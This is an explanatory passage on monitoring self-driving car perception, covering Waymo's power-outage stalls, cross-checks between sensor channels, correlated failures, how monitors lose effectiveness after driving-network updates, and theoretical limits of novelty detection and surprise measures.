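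Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above usual and the assistants took longer to answer. Some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

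The requests therefore explain some of the stopped cars, but it is unclear how many. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo says these included stops caused by traffic and other drivers' erratic behaviour, and did not publish a separate count of cars waiting for confirmation. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on autonomously. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority.

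Many of the confirmation requests look like false alarms, since the cars could usually cross dark junctions safely. On an ordinary day, such a request takes an assistant a few seconds. During the power cut, hundreds of cars were driving among dark signals at once, and the assistants fell behind. If, hypothetically, 12 requests arrived each minute and the assistants could answer only 10, then after half an hour 60 cars would be waiting, and the last would wait six minutes. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco's report on a city hearing.

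SFCTA says that at least three stopped Waymo cars hindered emergency services. An ambulance was 40 minutes late, and Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. City staff who called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews had to wait, in one case for 53 minutes.

Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, a safety researcher, described the episode as a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. Waymo certainly could have had more assistants available or suspended its service sooner. But its software also made any car without an answer stay where it was, even if it was blocking a junction. Some robotaxis were also blocking each other. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, assistants may need to move certain cars before others, which is difficult if their system handles each car separately.

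Waymo has since added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

This change makes sense given the base rates. On a normal day, very few signals are dark, so if the perception system reports a dark one, there is a fair chance that it has missed a lit signal. During a blackout, the report is much more likely to be correct, and requesting confirmation is less useful. But the change also removes a check on perception. If one signal in the area still has power and a car misreads its red light as dark, the car could stop, treat the junction as a four-way stop and then cross on red without requesting confirmation.

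## Checking one channel against another

A car can also check its perception without human help by comparing two channels that observe the same street. A channel is one or more sensors and the software that interprets their data. If the lidar channel reports a pedestrian ahead and the camera channel reports an empty road, at least one is wrong. The car can detect the error without knowing what is really there, and without the internal signals that monitors of a single model rely on.

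Agreement between two channels proves less than disagreement does, because both can make the same mistake, just as two networks with the same gap in their training can. The comparison then raises no alarm.

### Finding the faulty channel

A disagreement doesn't show which channel is wrong, though sometimes that doesn't matter. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. A train can wait at a red signal, but a car that stopped at every disagreement would block traffic and might be hit from behind, so it would help to identify the faulty channel.

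*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a general method for identifying faults in a perception system. Engineers first list the failure modes, which are the ways each module can go wrong. They then write diagnostic tests, each of which covers some failure modes and either passes or fails. The full set of results is called the syndrome. A diagnostic graph links each test to the failure modes it covers, and software searches the graph for the smallest set of faults that would explain the syndrome.

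The graph also determines how many faults the method can identify. A system is κ-diagnosable if the syndrome is always enough to identify exactly which faults are present when there are at most κ of them. This requires that no two different sets of up to κ faults can produce the same syndrome.

Suppose a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar module that all cover the same stretch of road, and one test compares each pair. A test passes if both modules are right and fails if only one is wrong. If both are wrong, the test can pass or fail, depending on whether they are wrong in the same way.

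| What is wrong | Camera–lidar test | Camera–radar test | Lidar–radar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Camera | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Lidar | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Radar | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Camera and lidar | Either | Fail | Fail |
| All three | Either | Either | Either |

The top four rows all differ, so the car can identify any single fault, which makes the system 1-diagnosable. But if the camera and lidar both miss the same pedestrian, the test between them passes and the results match those for a faulty radar. The explanation with the fewest faults is that the radar has detected a pedestrian who isn't there, so the car would reject the radar's output, though only the radar was right. If all three miss the pedestrian, every test passes.

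Tests like these need at least 2κ + 1 modules to identify κ faults. With two modules, a car can detect a fault but not locate it, and it would need at least five to be sure of identifying two faults.

### Cross-checks in a simulator

Antonante and colleagues applied their method to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a driving simulator. They monitored its camera, lidar and radar detectors and the module that fuses their results. Eighteen tests compared the outputs in pairs, checking for missing or falsely detected objects, positions that differed by 2.5 metres or more, and conflicting labels.

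The number of faults Antonante and colleagues could guarantee to identify depended on how reliable the tests were. It was five if a test always failed when anything it covered was wrong, and three if a test could wrongly pass only when everything it covered was wrong. If a test could pass whatever faults were present, they could not guarantee identifying any. They describe this kind of test as the easiest to build.

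A test for missing objects can miss a fault if it only compares the number of objects that two modules report. If the camera misses a pedestrian and the lidar misses a cyclist, the counts still match and the test passes. A test that compares the objects' positions might catch the mistake, but only if the pedestrian and the cyclist are far enough apart.

Because real tests are unreliable, the researchers also tried methods that estimate the most probable faults. The best method was 93% accurate in identifying whether each failure mode was present, but it found only about two-thirds of the faults that occurred. It was right 77% of the time about whether anything was wrong at all. A simple rule that raised an alarm whenever any test failed did better, at 89%, because the other method sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm.

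In one scenario, the simulated car drove towards a deer that its radar detected and its camera missed. The monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car got closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar and camera both missed it, and because their outputs matched, the alarm stopped for a few metres. It resumed when the deer came back into the radar's view. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test would take into account that an animal is unlikely to vanish. A car that braked to a halt at the first alarm would have been safe, but one that sped up again when the alarm stopped might not have been.

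### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose each of two channels misses 1 object in 10,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object only 1 time in 100 million. Now suppose that 1% of each channel's misses are common-cause failures, in which a single cause, such as thick spray from a lorry, makes both channels miss the same object. These failures alone make both channels miss 1 object in a million, about a hundred times the rate for independent misses.

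In general, if each channel misses a share *p* of objects, and a share *s* of those misses has a common cause, both channels miss a share of about *sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)². The first term is usually much larger, which limits what engineers can gain by improving each channel separately. In the example, even if they eliminated nine-tenths of the independent misses in both channels, the spray would keep the joint rate at about 1 in a million.

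Mobileye divides perception into a camera-only subsystem and a radar-lidar subsystem, and calculates the probability of missing a critical object by multiplying the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. Each subsystem also combines different detection methods. For instance, the camera subsystem finds vehicles both by recognising their appearance and by triangulating between several views.

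*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues against the more traditional design, which fuses all the sensors into a single channel. In that design, mud on the camera lens or a metal plate that interferes with the radar can corrupt the car's only model of its surroundings. If two subsystems can each drive the car alone, one can take over when the other is unavailable.

Separate subsystems could also greatly reduce the testing needed. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) calculate the reduction in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. Suppose developers want 95% confidence that perception causes no more than one fatal accident in 5 billion kilometres. They would have to test the whole system for about 15 billion kilometres without a fatal accident. By the paper's formula, they would have to test two independent subsystems for only about 260,000 kilometres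 each without a failure, which makes the combined distance almost 29,000 times shorter.

The car still needs a rule for what to do when the subsystems disagree. If it brakes whenever either one reports an object, it rarely misses a real object, but it also brakes for false detections from either one. Requiring both to report the object makes false braking rare, but the car then won't brake for a pedestrian that either subsystem misses.

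### Evidence on shared errors

In the 2017 paper that introduced RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the probability of two subsystems making the same type of error is at most *c* times the product of their separate probabilities, which is a weaker assumption than complete independence. In the spray example, *c* is about 100. They argue that different sensors have different weaknesses, since bad weather affects cameras more than radar, and stray metal objects affect radar more than cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report objects that aren't there. This is a reasonable argument for a moderate *c*, but fog can also stop a lidar from detecting a distant object, and then both sensors make the same type of error.

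The classic evidence against assuming that channels fail independently comes from ordinary software. In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities work separately to write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers then ran a million random tests on each version.

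Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of tests, and six of those never failed. Yet as many as eight programs failed on the same input. If the failures had been independent, the chance of seeing this even once in a million tests would have been less than 1 in 10 billion, even at the highest failure rates consistent with these figures. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. They suspected that people make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, and the students did give surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts were hardest.

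Some supporters of writing multiple versions criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment shows that keeping development teams apart isn't enough to make their products fail independently. It doesn't show how often two sensors fail together, because a camera and a radar differ far more than two Pascal programs that read the same numbers. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* draws a similar distinction between parts that wear out, whose failures are often independent, and software with design faults.

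Gottschalk and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks that classify small images. Errors had a correlation close to 0.60 even between networks with different training data, designs and starting values. If two channels each miss a share *p* of objects and their misses have a correlation ρ, both miss a share of *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). If each channel misses 1 object in 10,000, a correlation of 0.01 is enough for both to miss about 1 in a million, the joint rate in the spray example. At a correlation of 0.60, each channel would miss about 60% of the objects the other missed.

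Training the networks to make uncorrelated errors made each one less accurate. Giving them different views of three-dimensional digits, a simple stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough to achieve the saving in testing that independent errors would allow. The datasets were small academic ones with no street scenes, so the figures may not apply to cars. The results still support Mobileye's decision to separate its subsystems by sensor, but they cast doubt on simply multiplying the subsystems' error rates.

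Measuring the correlation directly is also very hard. To show with 95% confidence that two channels miss the same object no more than once in 100 million objects, engineers would have to check about 300 million objects without finding one that both channels missed. They had assumed independence to avoid this much testing. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and found that subjective arguments for independence were too weak to replace experiments.

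*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that building a fully independent channel for a function as complex as automatic emergency braking is typically neither economically feasible nor desirable. Engineers can more realistically look for conditions that would make several channels fail at once. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers instead of by the number of sensors. For example, a second camera helps if the first one breaks, but it does little when glare from a low sun affects both.

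### When better driving weakens the monitor

A measurement of how well one channel catches another's errors may not stay accurate. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli studied what happens when developers improve the driving software but leave its monitor unchanged (*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, 2022).

Researchers trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions of it as training progressed. The monitor was a conventional program that used lidar, which the driving network did not. It tracked objects ahead and triggered emergency braking if the car came too close to one. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, one for every combination of 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds.

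The researchers first ran each scenario without the monitor. If the car crashed, they replayed the same drive and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the crash, so they could count the crashes it prevented. The table compares the second version of the network with the fifth, which crashed least without the monitor.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without the monitor | Crashes prevented by the monitor | Crashes per km with the monitor |
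|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | Second | 0.48 | 73% | 0.130 |
| | Fifth | 0.32 | 54% | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |
| Twice both | Second | 0.74 | 74% | 0.192 |
| | Fifth | 0.55 | 60% | 0.220 |

Without the monitor, the fifth version crashed less than the second in every kind of traffic, but with the monitor it crashed more. In traffic with twice the vehicles, it had 26% fewer crashes without the monitor and 18% more with it.

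Terrosi and colleagues explain that the network had learned to handle many situations in which the monitor used to step in, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes were ones the monitor couldn't correct. This explains the monitor's lower success rate but not, by itself, the extra crashes, because removing easy cases leaves the number of hard ones unchanged. The fifth version must also have got into more situations that the monitor couldn't handle. With twice the vehicles, these situations rose from 0.17 to 0.20 per kilometre, while the crashes the monitor could prevent fell from 0.52 to 0.31.

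If a developer had tested the monitor with the second version of the network and assumed it would work equally well with the fifth, they would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four kinds of traffic. The actual figure was 0.174. Terrosi and colleagues therefore recommend testing the network and monitor together after every update, which takes far more work than testing them separately.

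The study shows that this can happen, but not how often. The simulated car drove very poorly, and even the best version crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in normal traffic. The researchers studied only one training run and gave no margins of error, so the small difference in normal traffic may be due to chance. The monitor also could not cause crashes under their method, whereas unnecessary emergency braking can cause them on a real road. Still, every version was safer with the monitor than without it, and the fifth version with the monitor was safer than the first.

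### The Dependability Cage

Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany have tried cross-checking in a real car. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes their design, which has several AI perception models and two monitors. One monitor compares the models' outputs, and the design excludes any model whose output conflicts with the majority. The other looks for objects or behaviour unlike the training data. If it finds any, the car switches to a simpler perception program that uses fixed geometric rules to recognise objects in lidar data.

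The comparison covers only a zone around the car, and the zone's size depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. This avoids alarms about distant objects that do not affect safety and about objects that only one sensor can see.

The researchers tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. For the comparison, they put a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar model registered some points but did not identify a vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the monitor detected the conflict and the car made an emergency stop. Stopping was sensible because the box was in the way, but the monitor had not established which model was right.

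Aslam and colleagues tested the novelty monitor by having a person lie down in front of the car. The monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car stopped. After they retrained the perception model on the recording, the model recognised the person, and the monitor no longer raised an alarm or triggered an emergency stop. They do not report how the car then dealt with the person in its path.

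The researchers call these trials qualitative and report no rates of misses or false alarms. They tested each monitor separately and did not test the switch to the simpler perception program. They could not test majority voting because they had only two models, and two models that disagree have no majority. They also did not stage a scene in which both models made the same mistake, which a comparison cannot detect. They plan to test the complete system on public roads, where they could start to measure how often such shared mistakes happen.

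## Why no monitor can catch every failure

Suppose a car is following another across a bridge at 20 m/s, 60 metres behind. In the worked example for RSS, the car needs a gap of 56.5 metres on an ordinary road, but 117 metres on ice that limits its braking to 2 m/s². If the ice is thin and clear, the car's sensors may record the same data as they would on a wet bridge. The monitor would then receive the same input in both cases, even though following at 60 metres is a failure only on the ice.

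A monitor can use only its input, so it must treat the two bridges alike. It either stays quiet and misses the failure on the ice, or warns and raises a false alarm on the wet road. Warning at random doesn't help either. A monitor that warns with probability *q* misses the icy failure with probability 1 − *q* and raises a false alarm on the wet bridge with probability *q*. These two probabilities always add up to 1. A larger neural network or a faster computer would have the same problem.

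### Choosing the rarer mistake

Engineers can still choose whether the monitor risks missing a failure or giving a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the car is failing, given everything the monitor has observed. Staying silent is then wrong with probability *p*, and warning is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. No monitor with the same observations can have a probability of error below the smaller of these two numbers.

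If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the monitor makes the fewest mistakes by never warning. In a million crossings with the same observation, it would miss all of the roughly 100 failures. A monitor that always warned would catch all 100 but raise 999,900 false alarms. Warning is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 9,999 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is more plausible when the warning triggers a mild response than a drastic one.

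Better sensors can improve these odds. Suppose engineers add a sensor that measures road surface temperature, and the surface is below freezing on 1 crossing in 100, including all the icy ones. On those crossings *p* rises to 1 in 100, and on the rest it falls to zero. A monitor that warns only below freezing still catches all 100 failures, with 9,900 false alarms instead of 999,900. The car can also gather evidence as it drives, such as whether its wheels slip when it brakes, but by then it may be too close to the car in front.

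The argument also depends on the reference model. It applies when failure is defined by facts that the car's data do not settle, such as the actual grip of the road. Failure could instead be defined only by whether the car drove sensibly given its data. If that standard required a gap of 117 metres on any bridge that might be icy, the car would be failing on both bridges, and a monitor could detect both failures. Under a more lenient standard of the same kind, neither crossing would be a failure, even if the ice caused a crash.

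### When a monitor can learn to detect novelty

Even when two situations produce different data, a monitor has to learn which differences matter. Theorists have studied this problem in novelty detection, where the learner trains only on familiar examples.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm could reliably detect novel inputs. They considered pairs of probability distributions, one for familiar inputs and one for novel ones. Novelty detection is learnable for a collection of such pairs if, as its training data grow, some algorithm's error approaches the lowest its type of classifier can achieve, at a rate that holds for every pair in the collection.

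Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can succeed if the collection includes every possible pair, except in trivial cases where the classifiers cannot separate inputs at all. The difficulty comes from overlap, where the same input could be familiar or novel. Suppose 10% of familiar inputs and 50% of novel inputs look alike, and the classifier handles all the others correctly. It can either accept the ambiguous inputs as familiar or flag them as novel.

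| Share of all inputs that are novel | Error rate if it accepts them | Error rate if it flags them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 25% | 5% |

The better choice depends on how common novel inputs are, which a learner cannot estimate if it trains only on familiar inputs.

Ruling out overlap is not enough to make novelty detection learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that it remains impossible under three conditions, even if no input can be both familiar and novel:

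- For every input, at least one of the available classifiers would flag it as novel.
- The classifiers have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that they can sort into two groups in every possible way.
- There is no limit to how many different inputs a classifier can accept as familiar.

A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that a system can learn from labelled examples of every class, but this guarantee doesn't cover novelty detection, because familiar examples alone don't show where the familiar region ends.

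Fang and colleagues prove that, for fully connected neural networks (a standard design), novelty detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital cameras meet this condition, but the number of possible one-megapixel colour pictures has more than 7 million digits, so no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. A guarantee that depends on this number being finite is therefore of little practical use.

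Choosing a better alarm threshold would not remove these limits. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for AUROC, a measure that does not depend on a threshold.

Novelty detection becomes much easier if there is a gap between familiar and novel inputs. A monitor can then store its training examples and flag any input that is too far from the nearest one. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) worked out how much this and other assumptions help. They distinguish between learning the task eventually, with no advance limit on the number of examples needed, and learning it from a number of examples that can be set in advance and is enough in every case.

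| Assumption about familiar and novel inputs | Learnable eventually? | Learnable from a number of examples set in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide. | No | No |
| They are more than a fixed distance apart. | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| They never coincide, and the probability density of one kind varies smoothly. | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
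| They never coincide, and the familiar region has no holes or dents. | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the familiar inputs also have a probability density. | Yes | No, even if the familiar region has a limited size |

The result for inputs that merely never coincide is stronger than the earlier theorem, because it holds however flexible the classifiers are.

Street scenes may not have a clear gap between familiar and novel data. Fog thickens gradually, from a light haze that is common in the training data to a density absent from it. Engineers also cannot confirm that a gap exists by studying familiar data, because the gap depends on what the novel data will look like.

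The theorems rule out a single algorithm that can learn to detect every kind of novelty in every setting. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers need different algorithms for different situations. A detector for one danger, such as heavy smoke, could still work well. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may perform reasonably because real data are easier to handle than the worst cases a proof has to cover.

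### Why novelty is a poor guide to error

Even a perfect novelty detector would miss many failures. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) point out that a network can misread a familiar scene or handle a strange one well. They define a perfect monitor as one that warns exactly when the network's answer *f*(*x*) for an input *x* differs from the correct answer Ω(*x*), whether or not the input is novel.

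Brightened photographs show the difference between an unfamiliar input and a failure. One network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly and 80.4% after moderate brightening. If a monitor rejected every brightened image as novel, about four-fifths of its alarms would be false, because the network had classified those images correctly.

Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect novelty detector by giving it the correct labels for which images were novel. They tested it on 27 combinations of familiar and novel images with two networks each, for a total of 54 tests. In 18 of these tests, the novel images showed kinds of object the network had not been trained to recognize. In most of those 18, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and all the errors it missed were on familiar images. It missed an even larger share when the novel images were familiar ones altered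 by changes such as blurring or by deliberate attempts to fool the network.

The share of errors a novelty detector misses depends on how common novel images are. If a network is right on 93.7% of familiar images and always wrong on novel ones, a perfect novelty detector misses about 6% of the network's errors when half the images are novel. When only 1% are novel, it misses 86%, because most errors then occur on familiar images. Everyday driving is probably closer to the 1% case.

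These experiments used small images of single objects and house numbers, so the exact figures may not apply to cars. However, tests on the driving network VAD had a similar result. Novelty scores predicted bad plans hardly better than guessing.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common detectors measure something other than whether an input is of a new kind. Some measure how far a network's internal values are from those for its training data, and others measure the uncertainty in its choice of label.

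For example, the researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had never required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its internal values for the two overlapped. A detector based on those values had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Li and colleagues estimated the best result any such detector could achieve by training a classifier on the internal values for both familiar and novel images. A real detector would not have the novel images to train on. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult set of images, where a perfect score is 1. They call this error irreducible, which may be too strong, because their classifier was linear and a more complex one might separate the images better.

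The dog experiment resembles the icy bridge, except that the network removed the difference between the two cases. The camera records different pictures of a cat and a dog, but the network can turn them into nearly the same internal values. A monitor that reads only those values can't tell the animals apart, but one that reads the original picture may be able to.

Detectors based on a network's uncertainty also performed poorly. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, they accepted more than 60% of novel ones on average. The uncertainty from ensembles and similar methods can also become less useful for detecting novelty as the training data grow, because the networks become more certain.

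Li and colleagues also question whether flagging unfamiliar inputs is always the right goal. A car that drives well in unfamiliar drizzle is more useful than one that reports the drizzle and stops. In one of their experiments, training a network to give low-confidence predictions on unusual images reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar objects. These objections don't rule out monitors that learn from actual driving errors, although the training labels for such monitors can omit errors that nobody noticed.

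### A learner that knows what it knows

Under one strong condition, some learners can guarantee that they never make a silent error. In "knows what it knows" learning, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced in 2008, the learner may decline to answer, but every answer it gives must be correct. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes the aim as learning the truth with as few abstentions as possible.

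In the simplest version, the learner starts with a list of hypotheses and answers only when all of them agree. When they disagree, it abstains, receives the correct answer and deletes every hypothesis that was wrong. If the list includes the true hypothesis, the learner never deletes it, so any unanimous answer must be correct. Each abstention removes at least one false hypothesis, so a learner that starts with *N* hypotheses abstains at most *N* − 1 times.

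Suppose a car has to learn where pedestrians may step into the road. Under hypothesis A, they step out only at crossings. Under B, they step out at crossings and bus stops. Under C, which is true, they also step out from between parked cars. The table shows what happens at each place before the car has ruled out any hypotheses.

| Place | A | B | C | Answer with all three | Answer without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
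| Crossing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (correct) | Yes (correct) |
| Fenced road | No | No | No | No (correct) | No (correct) |
| Bus stop | No | Yes | Yes | Abstains | Abstains |
| Parked cars | No | No | Yes | Abstains | No (wrong) |

If the car has all three hypotheses and comes to a bus stop first, it abstains and deletes A. When it reaches a row of parked cars, B and C disagree, so it abstains again and deletes B. After these two abstentions, all its answers are correct.

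Without C, hypotheses A and B both predict that nobody will step out from between parked cars, so the car doesn't abstain and nothing inside it indicates a mistake. Uber's test car in Tempe had a similar gap because its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

If a pedestrian does step out, both A and B are wrong, and the car has clear evidence that the truth was never on its list of hypotheses. But it gets that evidence only after the pedestrian is in the road.

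A longer list of candidate rules is more likely to include the correct one, but its rules also conflict more often. If the car started with every possible yes-or-no rule, then at any new place half of the remaining rules would give yes and half would give no, so the car would abstain there however much experience it had.

Garov and Chaudhuri use a similar method to detect novelty. Their basic procedure accepts an input as familiar only if it would be familiar in every situation that fits the training data. It never misses a novel input as long as the real situation is among those it considers, but it may flag many familiar inputs as novel.

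A relaxed form of "knows what it knows" learning allows a fixed number of wrong answers. According to *Online Learning with Abstention*, the analysis of this version also assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses. The guarantee therefore suits a task whose possible answers engineers can list, but not a street where something unanticipated may happen.

### Dietterich and Manheim on proving safety

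Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, argues that nobody can prove a system safe in an open world, where it may encounter things its designers did not foresee. To drive cautiously whenever it should, a car would have to recognize every gap in its own knowledge. It can detect unknown things only if its internal representation keeps them separate from known ones, and Dietterich believes no one can guarantee this. He thinks the best available approach is to train the representation on as much of the world's known variety as possible.

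He sees the same difficulty in prediction. Companies keep selling new kinds of personal transport, and people who use them move in very different ways. A car may detect a person ahead but still predict their movement poorly.

Dietterich's requirement of perfect knowledge is stronger than a safety proof needs. A car that overestimates its uncertainty may drive too cautiously, but underestimating it is usually the dangerous mistake. A "knows what it knows" learner can avoid that mistake without measuring its ignorance precisely, but only if its hypotheses include the true one, which nobody can guarantee in an open world. Dietterich's conclusion therefore still holds under a weaker requirement.

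Dietterich was responding to David Manheim, a researcher who works on risks from AI. Manheim had argued that engineers could prove certain safety properties of self-driving cars by combining RSS with formally verified software and an analysis of how often the sensors fail. He accepts that safety in an open world cannot be proved in general, but replies that engineers can still prove the narrower claim that a car will not cause crashes as long as certain assumptions hold. Dietterich suggested stating those assumptions explicitly and measuring progress by how far engineers can reduce them, and Manheim agreed.

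Manheim is right that an open world doesn't invalidate a conditional proof. But much of the difficulty remains, because he assumes engineers can estimate perception errors with failure rates and redundancy, as they do for hardware. A failure rate measured on clear streets may be far too low for a street full of smoke, and Dietterich's objection concerns such unfamiliar conditions.

A conditional proof also gives engineers a list of assumptions for a monitor to check. The car can measure its response time and compare its actual braking with the value in the proof, but it has no similar way to check that it has detected every road user nearby.

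### Would a perfect monitor have to be a perfect driver?

Building a perfect monitor may be at least as hard as building a perfect driver. If engineers had a monitor that recognised every failure, they might not need a separate driving policy, because a simple program could propose one action after another until the monitor accepted one.

The argument is strongest for yes-or-no questions. If a detector reports no pedestrian ahead and a perfect monitor warns that the report is wrong, there must be a pedestrian. Together, the detector and monitor would always give the correct answer, so a perfect monitor would solve pedestrian detection.

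For other tasks, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku that may take half an hour to solve but a minute to check. A car planning a path through a busy junction has to search through many combinations of speed and steering, while a monitor can check whether the one chosen path keeps the distances that RSS requires. Manheim relies on this difference when he suggests letting an unverified AI system drive while simpler, proven code blocks any action that would break the rules.

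Ferreira and colleagues describe simplicity as a key characteristic of safety monitors because it helps make them reliable. In their example, a mobile factory robot must not hit people. Its monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects. It doesn't need information about what the obstacle is or where the robot is going.

This method is harder to use on a road. Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser signal can't distinguish the two, and a car that stopped for everything would be too cautious to be useful. The monitor therefore has to interpret camera images, the same task that perception may have got wrong. Manheim's proposal has a similar problem, because if the proven code can't rely on perception, it may have to block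 so many actions that the car cannot drive properly.

Checking a car's driving is easier than driving mainly when the monitor already has accurate information about the street. Even then, some checks require the same judgment as driving, such as deciding whether 17 mph is too fast beside a school queue.

The objection applies only to perfect monitors, and an imperfect one can still prevent many crashes. The lidar monitor that Terrosi and colleagues simulated could only brake, not drive the car, but it prevented more than half of the crashes.

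## How missed hazards come to light after the event

A failure that no monitor catches during a drive can still be discovered afterwards, for example when a pedestrian steps out where the car had predicted nobody would.

An unanticipated event is one that the system's own predictions did not allow for. It is an anticipation failure if the reference model would have allowed for it. To recognise an anticipation failure in hindsight, somebody has to observe the event. If a child stays behind a parked van, for example, there is no event to investigate. Investigators also need the car's earlier prediction to tell whether the event contradicted it. They also need a standard for what the car should have allowed for, because the event may have been one that no reasonable driver would expect.

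A bystander's video can show the event, the car's records can contain the prediction, and traffic law can provide the standard, so the car doesn't have to supply all three.

### Surprise as a number

Surprise here is a numerical measure of how far an observation departs from the prediction. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, by three Waymo researchers, starts from two existing measures.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of an event's predicted probability, or −log *P*(*x*). Base-2 logarithms give surprisal in bits. An event has a surprisal of 1 bit if its predicted probability was one half, 2 bits if it was one quarter, and zero if it was 1.

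Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes the car's beliefs. For each possible outcome, it multiplies the new probability by the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, then adds up the results.

Suppose an automated car is following another car at 20 m/s and estimates a 1% chance that the driver ahead is about to stop rather than drive on. It then detects the car ahead braking hard. Assume that 99% of drivers who are about to stop brake this hard, and that 1% of drivers who will drive on also brake this hard briefly.

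The predicted probability of hard braking was 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 1.98%, so the surprisal is −log₂(0.0198), about 5.7 bits. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the driver is stopping rises to 0.0099/0.0198, or 50%. The change in belief is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), about 2.3 bits.

| Earlier probability of a stop | Surprisal of hard braking | Probability of a stop afterwards | Change in belief |
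|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7 bits | 50% | 2.3 bits |
| 10% | 3.2 bits | 92% | 2.6 bits |
| 50% | 1.0 bit | 99% | 0.9 bits |

Surprisal is lower when the car has assigned the stop a higher probability beforehand, but the car's belief changes most in the middle row. If the car initially gave a stop a very low probability, one burst of braking raises that probability to only about one half.

A measure based on beliefs can also react sooner. When a car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², after 0.2 seconds it is only 16 centimetres behind where it would otherwise have been, which a position sensor might barely register. If it keeps braking, it will be 16 metres behind after two seconds, so its predicted position changes a great deal before its actual position does.

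### Measuring surprise in traffic

The Waymo researchers applied these measures to two real events involving other vehicles, which nearby Waymo cars had recorded. In the first, a vehicle suddenly cut in front of another. In the second, a vehicle braked abruptly in the middle of a right turn, and the vehicle behind had to respond.

Their predictions came from a neural network trained on recorded traffic. It produces several possible paths for each road user, each with a probability and a spread of possible positions along it. To measure surprisal at a given moment, the researchers used the prediction the network had made for that moment one second beforehand. To measure the change in belief, they compared a new prediction with one made two seconds earlier about the same point in the future. They call this two-second interval the history window.

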